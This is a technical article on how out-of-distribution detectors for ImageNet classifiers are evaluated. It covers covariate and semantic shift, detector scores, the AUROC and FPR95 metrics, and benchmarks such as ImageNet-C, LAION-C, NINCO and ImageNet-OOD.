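# Corrupted Inputs and New Classes in the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detectors: ImageNet-C, Full-Spectrum OOD, OpenOOD and NINCO

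## Two ways a test image can differ from the training data, and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying images that show something outside the classes an image classifier was trained to recognise. An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, which its developers choose before training. A classifier of dog breeds therefore labels a photograph of a fox as a dog breed, often with high confidence. An OOD detector works alongside the classifier and flags such images, so that the system can pass them to a person, fall back to a safe state or make no prediction.

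Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which consist of test images that show the trained classes, test images that do not, and a measure of how well a detector separates the two groups. In large-scale work, the trained classes are usually the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.2 million training photographs of subjects such as animals, vehicles, tools and food. A test image can differ from these photographs in two separate ways. It may show a new class, or a trained class under unfamiliar conditions, such as a dog in fog or a dog drawn in charcoal. Benchmark designers disagree about whether a detector should flag the charcoal dog, and researchers keep finding trained classes in test sets that should contain only new ones. Either problem can change reported scores by more than the difference between the best detector and the simplest.

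A detector usually consists of a scoring function $s(x)$, which maps an image $x$ to a real number, and a threshold $\tau$. If $s(x) \ge \tau$, the detector accepts the image as in-distribution (ID), meaning that it shows a trained class. Otherwise it rejects the image as OOD. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) and *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) both define the problem this way. *In or Out?* also introduced NINCO, a test set of 5,879 images without any ImageNet-1K object. A single score cannot report a blurred image of a known class separately from an image of a new class, and this causes much of the trouble with these benchmarks.

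### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Covariate shift is a change in how the images look that leaves the labelling rule alone. Write $P_{tr}(x)$ and $P_{te}(x)$ for the distributions of training and test images, and $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability that image $x$ carries label $y$. Covariate shift then means

$$P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{te}(x), \qquad P_{tr}(y \mid x) = P_{te}(y \mid x).$$

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a network that learnt to recognise dogs from pictures of dogs in front of grass and is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The right label is still "dog". ImageNet-C tests for this kind of change using ImageNet photographs degraded with noise, blur and similar damage.

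Semantic shift occurs when test images belong to classes that were absent from training. Yang and colleagues define it as $Y_{tr} \cap Y_{te} = \emptyset$, where $Y_{tr}$ is the set of training classes and $Y_{te}$ is the set of test classes, so none of the classifier's labels is correct for any of these test images.

The two definitions overlap. A test set of foxes has a different distribution of images from a training set of dogs, because foxes look different from dogs. The rule that labels a picture of a fox "fox" is the same in training and testing, although no training image required it. So a set of fox pictures can meet both conditions of the covariate-shift definition. It differs from a covariate shift only in that "fox" is not one of the training classes.

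Defining semantic shift through probabilities alone gives odd results. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define it as a change in $P(y \mid x)$ while $P(x)$ stays the same. Taken literally, this means the same photographs get new labels, as when a kennel club splits one breed into two. Real test sets of new classes contain different photographs. Tamang and colleagues loosen the definition by requiring $P(y \mid x)$ to change but allowing $P(x)$ to change too.

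Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) define OOD differently in *OpenOOD v1.5*, which presents a common benchmark and software package for the field. They call a distribution OOD if some regions of the joint space of images and labels contain arbitrarily close to all of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. By this definition, a car labelled "car" is OOD for a training set of animals. A dog under very heavy noise would seem to be OOD too, since a clean training set contains almost no such images. Yet Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that a blurry dog is in-distribution. In practice everyone uses the list of classes to decide what is OOD, which is probably sensible.

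Images of new classes always differ from the training images in other ways too, so a detector could do well on a new-class test set by reacting to camera, lighting or style. Wang and colleagues point to a popular pairing that contains both shifts, with known classes from ImageNet and OOD images from Places, a collection of scene photographs.

Tamang and colleagues use "OOD" for both shifts, but work on OOD detection more often reserves it for images that show none of the trained classes. In that usage, an image of a trained class with an altered appearance is called covariate-shifted ID (csID).

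### Four kinds of test image

Wang and colleagues draw the two shifts as the axes of a chart with four corners. For example, a classifier might have learnt dog breeds from sharp daylight photographs.

| Class | Look | Example | What a detector of new classes should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | As in training | A sharp daylight photograph of a beagle | Accept |
| Known | Altered | A blurred beagle, or a charcoal drawing of one | Accept |
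| New | As in training | A sharp daylight photograph of a fox | Reject |
| New | Altered | A charcoal drawing of a fox | Reject |

In a standard evaluation, the ID side consists of ordinary photographs of known classes, so a detector that rejected every blurred image would not be penalized for it. A full-spectrum evaluation adds the blurred beagle to the ID side, so rejecting it lowers the detector's score. Zhang and colleagues defend the full-spectrum setting by arguing that a person sorting dogs from cars would not mark an oddly styled dog as unknown. Some researchers would rather have the detector reject any image that the classifier gets wrong, including a misclassified blurred beagle.

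A detector may reject a charcoal drawing of a fox because of the charcoal rather than because the fox is a new class. A test set full of such drawings overstates how well such a detector recognizes new classes. A photograph of a fox is a much cleaner test of whether the detector responds to the class.

It can even be unclear whether a class is new. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier with only two classes, "dog" and "vehicle". It may well have learnt to separate animals from vehicles, since that is enough to classify every training image correctly. A cat is not on the class list, but if the network has learnt that distinction, a cat is also an unusual example of a category it already uses. Yang and colleagues call this a semantically-grounded covariate shift. A classifier trained to separate a hundred dog breeds is presumably less able to rely on such a shortcut, though it could still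 classify a fox as a husky.

### How the common detectors compute a score

Most of the detectors in these benchmarks are post-hoc, meaning they use numbers computed by an already trained classifier without changing its weights. The classifier turns an image into a long list of numbers, the feature vector $h$, and its final linear layer converts $h$ into one logit per class, $o_1, \dots, o_C$. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, $p_c = e^{o_c} / \sum_j e^{o_j}$.

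The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p_c.$$

The hope is that the network spreads its probability more thinly when the picture shows a fox. Often it does not, and most later detectors are attempts to do better. Max-logit skips the softmax and takes the largest logit, $\max_c o_c$. The energy score takes the logarithm of the softmax's denominator:

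$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_c e^{o_c}.$$

An example with three classes shows how the energy score differs from MSP. Logits of 12, 6 and 6 give the top class a probability of 99.5%, and so do logits of 7, 1 and 1, because the softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. But the energy scores are about 12 and 7. Wang and colleagues describe max-logit and energy as "magnitude aware". In their experiments on small image sets, ID images had longer feature vectors than images of unseen classes, which they suspect is why both scores did well there.

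Mahalanobis distance works on the features directly. From the training images it takes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together, which records how much the features vary and how they vary jointly. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured relative to that spread:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (h - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c).$$

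A variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the image's distance to the training data as a whole from its distance to each class. K-nearest neighbours (KNN) measures distance to individual training images instead. It scales every feature vector to length one, and the score is the negative of the distance to the $k$-th closest training image. Bitterwolf and colleagues used $k = 1000$ in their tests.

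Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines features and logits. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most and measures how much of a new feature vector lies outside them. It rescales this leftover into the logit of an extra, virtual class. The score is minus the softmax probability of that class, so a larger leftover lowers the score.

ReAct and ASH change the network's internal values before scoring. ReAct caps unusually large features, recomputes the logits and calculates an energy score from them. ASH deletes a large portion of the activations in a late layer, simplifies the rest and usually also uses an energy score. SHE stores one template per class and scores an image by how close its features are to a template. In the OpenOOD tables, energy appears as EBO, max-logit as MLS and Mahalanobis distance as MDS.

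Each of these formulas measures some departure from the training images' features or logits. None has a term for "new class", so a badly blurred beagle may depart as far as a fox does.

### AUROC and FPR95

The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly drawn ID image scores higher than a randomly drawn OOD image, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 100% and random guessing gives 50%.

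Suppose four ID images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.3. The ID images at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both OOD images, while those at 0.6 and 0.4 score higher than only the OOD image at 0.3. The ID image therefore scores higher in six of the eight possible ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

Unlike AUROC, FPR95 measures a detector at a single threshold, which a working system needs. It is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Bitterwolf and colleagues compute it by setting the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the ID images, then measuring the share of OOD images it also accepts. Lower is better. In the example above, four ID images are too few to reach exactly 95%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.4 to accept all four. The detector then also accepts one of the two OOD images, so FPR95 is 50%.

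The OpenOOD paper, by Zhang and colleagues, defines FPR95 differently. It treats OOD images as positive, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues and Yang and colleagues treat ID images as positive. It also reverses the score, so that higher values mean an image looks more OOD. Its FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the OOD images.

The two FPR95 values can differ greatly. Suppose 90 of 100 ID images score 0.9, the other 10, which are difficult, score 0.1, and 100 OOD images all score 0.5. To accept 95 ID images, the detector must lower its threshold to 0.1, which also accepts every OOD image, so FPR95 is 100%. To catch 95 OOD images, it needs a threshold just above 0.5, which wrongly rejects only the 10 difficult ID images, so FPR95 is 10%. AUROC is 90% under either convention, because swapping the sides and reversing the scores does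 not change the outcome of any pair. Papers that use different conventions can therefore be compared on AUROC but not on FPR95. Unless stated otherwise, FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted.

Both numbers depend on the classifier as well as the scoring formula. Bitterwolf and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection from which ImageNet-1K was drawn. Averaged over NINCO's 64 new classes, the FPR95 was 27.5% for Mahalanobis distance and 51.9% for MSP. On a ResNet-50, a convolutional network without that pretraining, Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP, at 85.9% against 72.4%.

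### What happens to scores when test sets are pooled

Benchmark designers often pool several kinds of image on one side of the comparison, and labelling mistakes do some pooling of their own. The effect on AUROC follows from its definition as a probability. Suppose the ID set consists of several parts, and part $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the images. Drawing a random ID image amounts to picking part $i$ with probability $w_i$ and then drawing an image from it. By the law of total probability,

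$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_i w_i \, \text{AUROC}_i,$$

where $\text{AUROC}_i$ compares part $i$ alone with the whole OOD set. The same holds if the OOD set has the parts. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, prove the rule for risk scores, where the parts are groups of people.

In the worked example, if the ID images at 0.9 and 0.8 are sharp and the ones at 0.6 and 0.4 are blurred, the sharp pair is ranked correctly in all four of its comparisons, for an AUROC of 100%, and the blurred pair in two of four, for 50%. With equal shares the average is 75%, as before. If blurred images outnumbered sharp ones three to one and scored in the same way, the pooled figure would be 62.5%, even though the detector had not changed. A full-spectrum AUROC therefore depends on how many altered images the designers chose to add, and no proportion is obviously the right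 one. A reader who knows the pooled AUROC, the AUROC on ordinary images and the shares can work out the AUROC on the altered images.

When both sides have parts, every ID part meets every OOD part. With OOD shares $v_j$, the rule becomes

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_i \sum_j w_i v_j \, \text{AUROC}_{ij},$$

which *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) derives for two groups. The cross terms are easy to forget. Let a photographed beagle score 0.9, a drawn beagle 0.5, a photographed fox 0.7 and a drawn fox 0.3. On photographs alone the detector is perfect, and on drawings alone it is perfect too. Pooled, it manages three pairs out of four, because the drawn beagle scores below the photographed fox. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) makes the general point: good rankings inside each group do not guarantee a good ranking overall.

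Some published averages, however, weight data sets equally instead of pooling their images. Zhang and colleagues average AUROC this way within each group of data sets. For ImageNet-1K, their near-OOD group, which holds the new-class images that are hard to detect, consists of SSB-hard with 49,000 images and NINCO with 5,879. NINCO therefore has half the weight in that average, although it contains only about 11% of the group's images.

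Acceptance rates average in the same way, as long as the threshold is fixed. The FPR95 threshold depends only on the ID images, so pooling OOD sets does not change it. If a detector accepts 20% of one OOD set and 60% of another that is three times as large, its FPR95 on the two together is 50%.

Changing the ID set, by contrast, moves the threshold. Suppose a threshold of 0.6 accepts 95% of sharp ID images, 75% of blurred ones and 30% of OOD images. If the ID set has equal numbers of sharp and blurred images, that threshold accepts only 85% of it. To accept 95%, the threshold has to drop, say to 0.4, where the detector accepts 99% of the sharp images, 91% of the blurred ones and 55% of the OOD images. FPR95 therefore rises from 30% to 55%. Separate FPR95 figures for sharp and blurred images give only a range for the pooled figure, which must lie between them.

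Labelling mistakes obey the same arithmetic. Let a fraction $\beta$ of the supposed OOD set actually show known classes, and suppose those images score just like ordinary ID images. Against that part of the set the detector is comparing like with like, so its AUROC there is 50%. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, worked out the case in which both sets contain intruders. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the ID set shows new classes, their result, restated for AUROC, is

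$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{reported}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With a clean ID set and $\beta = 20\%$, a true AUROC of 90% becomes a reported 82%. The misplaced images also raise FPR95. A perfect detector would accept 95% of them, as it does other ID images, so its reported FPR95 would be 19%.

The formula makes the strong assumption that intruders score like clean ID images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in supposedly OOD photographs, either in the background or partly hidden, and a detector may well give such an image a lower score than a typical ID photograph. The AUROC against that part of the set is then above 50%, and the loss is smaller than the formula predicts. The mixture rule still holds, but applying it requires measuring how the detector scores the intruders.

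## Corrupted and restyled images of known classes: ImageNet-C and similar sets

A full-spectrum test needs images that show a trained class but look unlike the training photographs. Benchmark designers mostly take them from datasets built for robustness research, which studies how much accuracy a classifier loses when its inputs change. These datasets contain either altered ImageNet photographs or new pictures of the same classes. An altered photograph keeps its original label even if the object is no longer visible.

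### Construction of ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C from the 50,000 labelled photographs in ImageNet's validation set. They wrote 15 corruption algorithms in four families and ran each at five levels of severity.

| Family | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
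| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, frosted windows, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, mist, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting, local distortion, enlarged low-resolution images, file compression |

That gives 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Some corruptions are partly random, so the fog pattern, for example, differs from image to image. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little compression damage.

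They added four more corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning a model before the real test, and discouraged researchers from training on ImageNet-C's own corruptions. Some later papers, including *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), count all 19, so "ImageNet-C" does not always refer to the same images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built the set to test classification accuracy, not detection. For a classifier $f$ and a range of corruptions $C$, they wanted to estimate

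$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right],$$

the probability that the classifier still gives the right label $y$ after a typical corruption $c$. ImageNet-C has no new classes, and its metric involves no detection score or threshold. Its use in detection came later, as when OpenOOD put a sample of 10,000 of its images on the ID side. It suits that purpose in one respect, since every corrupted image has a clean twin. If a detector accepts the clean beagle and rejects the blurred one, only the blur can be responsible.

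### The corruption error

Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error (CE) divides the classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network from 2012:

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The division adjusts for how difficult each corruption is, because fog hides an object more often than a change of brightness does. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE).

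AlexNet gets 88.6% of images wrong under Gaussian noise and 56.5% under changed brightness, averaged over the five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich report CEs of 80% and 57% for a ResNet-50, which therefore gets about 71% and 32% of these images wrong. Its mCE of 76.7% is an average of errors relative to AlexNet's, not an error rate. Multiplying each of the 15 CEs by AlexNet's error on that corruption gives an average error of about 61%, or an accuracy of 39%, compared with 76.1% on clean images.

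A second measure, the relative CE, subtracts each network's error on clean images before comparing them. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises by 47 percentage points, from 23.9% to about 71%, and AlexNet's rises by 45, from 43.5% to 88.6%. The relative CE is the ratio of these increases, 47/45, or 104%, so ResNet-50 does better on noisy images only because its error on clean images is lower. Its relative mCE over all 15 corruptions is 105.0%, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks.

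Many ImageNet-C results use neither formula. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, for example, reports plain accuracy, so readers have to check which measure each paper uses before comparing results.

### New photographs, drawings and camera settings

ImageNet-C alters existing photographs, while ImageNet-V2 consists of newly collected ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) collected them by following the original process as closely as possible. The images come from Flickr and date from the same period as ImageNet's, according to *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), and there are three versions of 10,000 images each. The new images should look no different from the originals, but classifiers do worse on them, though the ranking of the classifiers hardly changes. This makes ImageNet-V2 a useful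 control for a detection benchmark, because a detector that rejects many of its images is reacting to something much subtler than blur.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch change the style of the images. *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (2022) reports that ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and that ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) notes that the renditions include paintings, cartoons, sculptures and origami. The labels depend on the convention that a depiction counts as the thing depicted. Most people would call a cartoon dog a dog, but a photograph of a stone lion is also an ordinary photograph of a statue.

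ImageNet-ES varies lighting and camera settings. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a screen in a dark room. They photographed each one repeatedly, with the ceiling lamps on or off and with different ISO, shutter speed and aperture settings. This produced 202,000 photographs, including 64,000 for the test set. A ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original images correctly, but only 50.2% of the photographs taken with manual settings and 32.2% of those taken with automatic exposure. With the best manual setting, it reached 80.1%.

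A screen emits its own light, unlike most objects, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that photographing one does not capture how light falls on real three-dimensional objects. The successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes them as pictures of printed images under six lighting conditions, which avoids the screen's light, though the printed images are still flat.

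Robustness to one of these shifts need not carry over to another. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods that digitally distort the training images. Compared with simpler digital distortions alone, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Replacing half of the training images with ImageNet-ES photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by about six points and on ImageNet-C by less than one. A detector that accepts a noisy beagle from ImageNet-C might well reject an overexposed one, so the choice of csID sets also affects a full-spectrum score.

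### Whether the corruptions are still unfamiliar

Covariate shift is a relation between test images and a particular training set. Noise and blur were new to classifiers that had trained only on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many current models first train on hundreds of millions or even billions of images from the web, which is full of blurry, grainy and over-compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that most of ImageNet-C's corruptions are therefore no longer out-of-distribution for these models. (They use the term for any unfamiliar input, not just for new classes.)

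They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions, for the names of the corruptions and easily found similar images. They also calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which is small when two collections of images have similar features. The distance from LAION to ImageNet-C was about 40, and the distance from LAION to their own new test set was about 70. Accuracy on ImageNet-C had levelled off across models, while accuracy on the new set still varied widely. The accuracy results are the weakest evidence, because a test set can be hard without being unfamiliar.

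Exposure to such images alone does not seem to be enough. *DINOv2* (2023) lists an ImageNet-C error score of 45.3 for a large OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, an even bigger web collection. That is slightly worse than the 43.9 of iBOT, a smaller model trained on ImageNet-22K, a superset of ImageNet-1K.

Newer models classify most of ImageNet-C correctly. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an error score of 19.6 for its model, compared with 22.7 for PEcore and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, two models trained on images paired with text. If the score is a plain error rate, DINOv3's accuracy on ImageNet-C is 80.4%, and if it is an mCE, the accuracy is higher. The model's accuracy is 88.4% on clean validation images and 81.4% on ImageNet-V2. So ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions lower its accuracy, on average, about as much as a new sample of ordinary photographs does.

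The new test set, LAION-C, uses distortions that are rare even on the web. Li and colleagues rebuilt images as mosaics of other pictures, redrew them in short vertical lines, shifted strips of them sideways ("glitch"), covered them with geometric shapes or with patches cut from other photographs ("stickers"), and changed the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. They applied these six distortions at five intensities to 4,368 validation images, which makes 131,040 test images. The labels are 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can take the test too, and 19 students did so in a laboratory.

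| | Accuracy on clean ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Accuracy on LAION-C, 16 categories |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, best model tested | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| ViT-H, pretrained on LAION-2B | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet-1K only | 81.2% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | not given | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not given | 50.2% |
| Best person | not given | 55.2% |
| Average person | not given | 47.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are 2024 models, and their successors probably do better. Even so, EVA-G and ResNet-50 differ by 9 points on clean images and by 48 on LAION-C.

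The same blurred image of a beagle can therefore be covariate-shifted for one classifier and almost ordinary for another. When a detector on a web-trained network accepts the image, the reason may be the network's training data rather than the detector's scoring formula.

High accuracy does not guarantee stable scores either. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while disrupting the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers. The researchers selected images whose predictions respond to corruption, so the effect is presumably smaller on a random sample. But MSP and similar detectors use such probabilities to calculate their scores, so they could reject a lightly corrupted image that the classifier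 gets right.

### Whether the class survives

Robustness research usually assumes that people can still recognise the corrupted images. *MoireDB* (2025), which presents a set of synthetic training images, states this as fact for ImageNet-C's corruption types. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people, but they ran no human test on ImageNet-C. They also described its severities as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing", which is hard to reconcile with every label remaining correct.

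In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed 7,718 online participants images with 14 types of corruption, nine of them from ImageNet-C. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of 16 broad categories. To compare corruptions, the researchers used a standard measure of perceived quality to rate the damage to each image from 0 (none) to 1 (all visual information gone).

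Human accuracy fell slowly until the damage reached a turning point, at about 0.8 for noise, and then fell steeply. With Gaussian noise above 0.85, the three most robust of the 21 networks were more accurate than people. ImageNet-C's own Gaussian noise covers 43.6% of the damage scale, almost none of it below 0.5. The range from 0.5 to 0.8 is only 30% of the scale, so some of ImageNet-C's noisy images must lie above 0.8, where human accuracy falls steeply.

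People might do better with more than a fifth of a second, but having only 16 categories made the test easier than choosing among ImageNet's much finer labels. Someone may still be able to tell that a blurred shape is a dog when the label "beagle" is no longer recoverable.

Classifier accuracy is a poor guide to where this happens. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) found that human accuracy dropped faster with blur than with noise, whereas network accuracy dropped faster with noise. In ImageNet-ES, a ResNet-50 classified only 4.5% of images correctly at the worst camera setting with the lamps on. Baek and colleagues say that some of their photographs have lost essential visual features, but that people could make out some of the worst-scoring photographs more easily than some of the best-scoring ones.

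To check that LAION-C's distorted images still contain enough information to be classified, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on images with the same distortions. With vertical lines at full intensity, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. With stickers at full intensity, which hide about 92% of the object, the fine-tuned model reached only 14.3%, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. A correct answer does not prove that the object is visible. Li and colleagues suspect that models use the remaining background, and open water, for example, makes "boat" a reasonable guess even when the boat is hidden.

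An image that no longer shows anything identifiable does not fit the definition of covariate shift, which requires $P(y \mid x)$ to stay the same. The pixels no longer make "beagle" more likely than the other classes, and the label only reflects which file the image came from. The image does not show a new class either. A benchmark that counts it as csID penalises detectors for sensibly rejecting it, and one that counts it as OOD rewards them for detecting noise.

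The penalty can be large. If a csID set has equal numbers of images at each of five severities, and half of the severity-5 images are unidentifiable, those unidentifiable images make up 10% of the set. A detector that scores every recognisable image above all the new-class images, and every unidentifiable image below them, has an AUROC of 90% and an FPR95 of 100%, as in the earlier example with 10 difficult ID images out of 100.

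No one seems to have measured the true share for ImageNet-C as a whole. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the internal representations of image models, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often obscures the target object. That also discards images that people can still recognise, such as many of the brightened ones. Reporting detection scores separately for each corruption and severity would keep those images and let readers see whether a detector starts rejecting images before people stop recognising them.

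## Test sets of new classes, and the change of appearance they bring with them

A detection benchmark also needs images of new classes. Almost any large image collection contains classes that ImageNet-1K does not, but collections also differ in their cameras, framing and most common subjects. A detector can use these differences to tell the new images from those in ImageNet-1K.

### Where the new-class images come from

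Some researchers take an existing dataset made for another purpose and keep only the classes that ImageNet-1K lacks. They take plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and surfaces from Textures. OpenImage-O was picked by hand from Open Images, a more general dataset made for object detection. Other researchers use ImageNet-21K, which has about 20,000 classes that are not in ImageNet-1K.

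ImageNet-O and SSB-hard both come from ImageNet-21K. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) explains that ImageNet-O contains pictures of other classes that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to an ImageNet-1K class. This selection favours images on which MSP fails, so ImageNet-O is a poor test for comparing MSP with other scores on a ResNet-50. SSB-hard is the difficult half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Wang and colleagues describe as an attempt to isolate semantic shift. SSB-hard has 980 classes, according to *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026).

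Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on these sets. The last column gives the lowest FPR95 that any of the 21 reached with a ResNet-50.

| Test set | Images | Source | Best FPR95, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 10,000 | Photographs of plants | 31.4% |
| Textures | 5,640 | Photographs of surfaces | 33.7% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | Open Images | 44.9% |
| Places | 10,000 | Photographs of scenes | 64.9% |
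| ImageNet-OOD | about 31,800 | ImageNet-21K | 64.1% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | ImageNet-21K | 69.2% |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | ImageNet-21K | 73.1% |

The sets from ImageNet-21K are much harder than the borrowed ones, except for Places, whose scenes often contain objects that ImageNet-1K covers. The gap probably arises because new classes from ImageNet-21K tend to be closer in meaning to the known ones, and their pictures look more like the training photographs. *COOkeD* (2025) says that sets far from the known classes usually also have a significant covariate shift, which makes them easier to detect. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) therefore recommends drawing the known and new classes from one dataset, as its own ImageNet-X does.

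### How appearance gives a new class away

Suppose that every ImageNet photograph came from one camera and every new-class photograph from another, and that a detector scored images only by how closely they matched the first camera's output. Its AUROC would be 100%, which would look like excellent detection of new classes. If the new-class photographs also came from the first camera, its AUROC would fall to 50%. The detector would also reject a beagle photographed with the second camera, even though beagle is an ImageNet class.

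Real detectors are less crude, but some have biases of this kind. Yang and colleagues looked for the images on which newer detectors' scores differed most from MSP's. ViM gave low scores to images that resembled textures, and ASH-B, a variant of ASH, gave low scores to images that resembled text. OpenImage-O seemed to contain more texture-like images than ImageNet-OOD. The images examined were a dozen extreme cases from each dataset, so they show what the detectors can react to but not how often it matters.

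Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how recognisable the usual test sets are. They fitted a linear detector to the features of 11 ImageNet classifiers, using images from half of a new-class set, and tested it on the other half. The AUROC averaged 98.9% over five sets, but fell to 91.7% when they fitted the detector on the other four sets instead. A score that used no OOD images reached 89.1%, so only about a quarter of the detector's apparent gain carried over to an unfamiliar set, and the rest came from learning to recognise a particular collection.

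The detector probably identified a collection in large part by its subject matter, and not necessarily by its camera or style. The loss was much larger when the detector was given which known classes an image resembled than when it was given only how far away the classes were. Most published post-hoc detectors also have far less freedom than this one. Lee and Kang found no inflation when they chose a single constant on a designated validation set, as is common in the field.

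### Building ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to keep the image source constant. ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K come from the same collection process, so images of new classes from the larger set should look much like images of the known ones. But it is difficult to decide which ImageNet-21K classes are really new.

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific. Yang and colleagues started with a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K and removed the ImageNet-1K classes along with all their ancestors and descendants. They removed "frozen dessert", for example, because some of its pictures show ice cream, a known class. ImageNet-O, by contrast, includes "pastry dough" as a new class even though "dough" is a known one.

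WordNet's tree does not record every such relation. For example, it does not place "cattle" under "herbivore", because it sorts living things both by biological group and by everyday category. Yang and colleagues therefore removed everything under "organism". The published class list has no animals, though it still includes nurses, astronauts and referees, whom WordNet also counts as organisms. The lack of animals is a large gap, since ImageNet-1K has more than a hundred dog breeds. A good result on ImageNet-OOD is weak evidence that a detector would notice an animal outside the ImageNet-1K classes.

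Another rule deals with the granularity of classes. A cat, for example, may not be new to a classifier that knows only "dog" and "vehicle". For every pair of known classes, Yang and colleagues found the ancestor they share in WordNet and moved each class up to one level below a shared ancestor. The ancestor of "dog" and "vehicle" is very general, and the dog's branch one level below it covers all living things, including cats, so cats do not count as new. If the classifier also knew "wolf", the dog's branch would be much narrower.

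This is a sensible way to make the list stricter, but it assumes that a network's categories match WordNet's. A network that distinguished dogs from vehicles by fur would have a different boundary, and we couldn't find that boundary from any list of class names.

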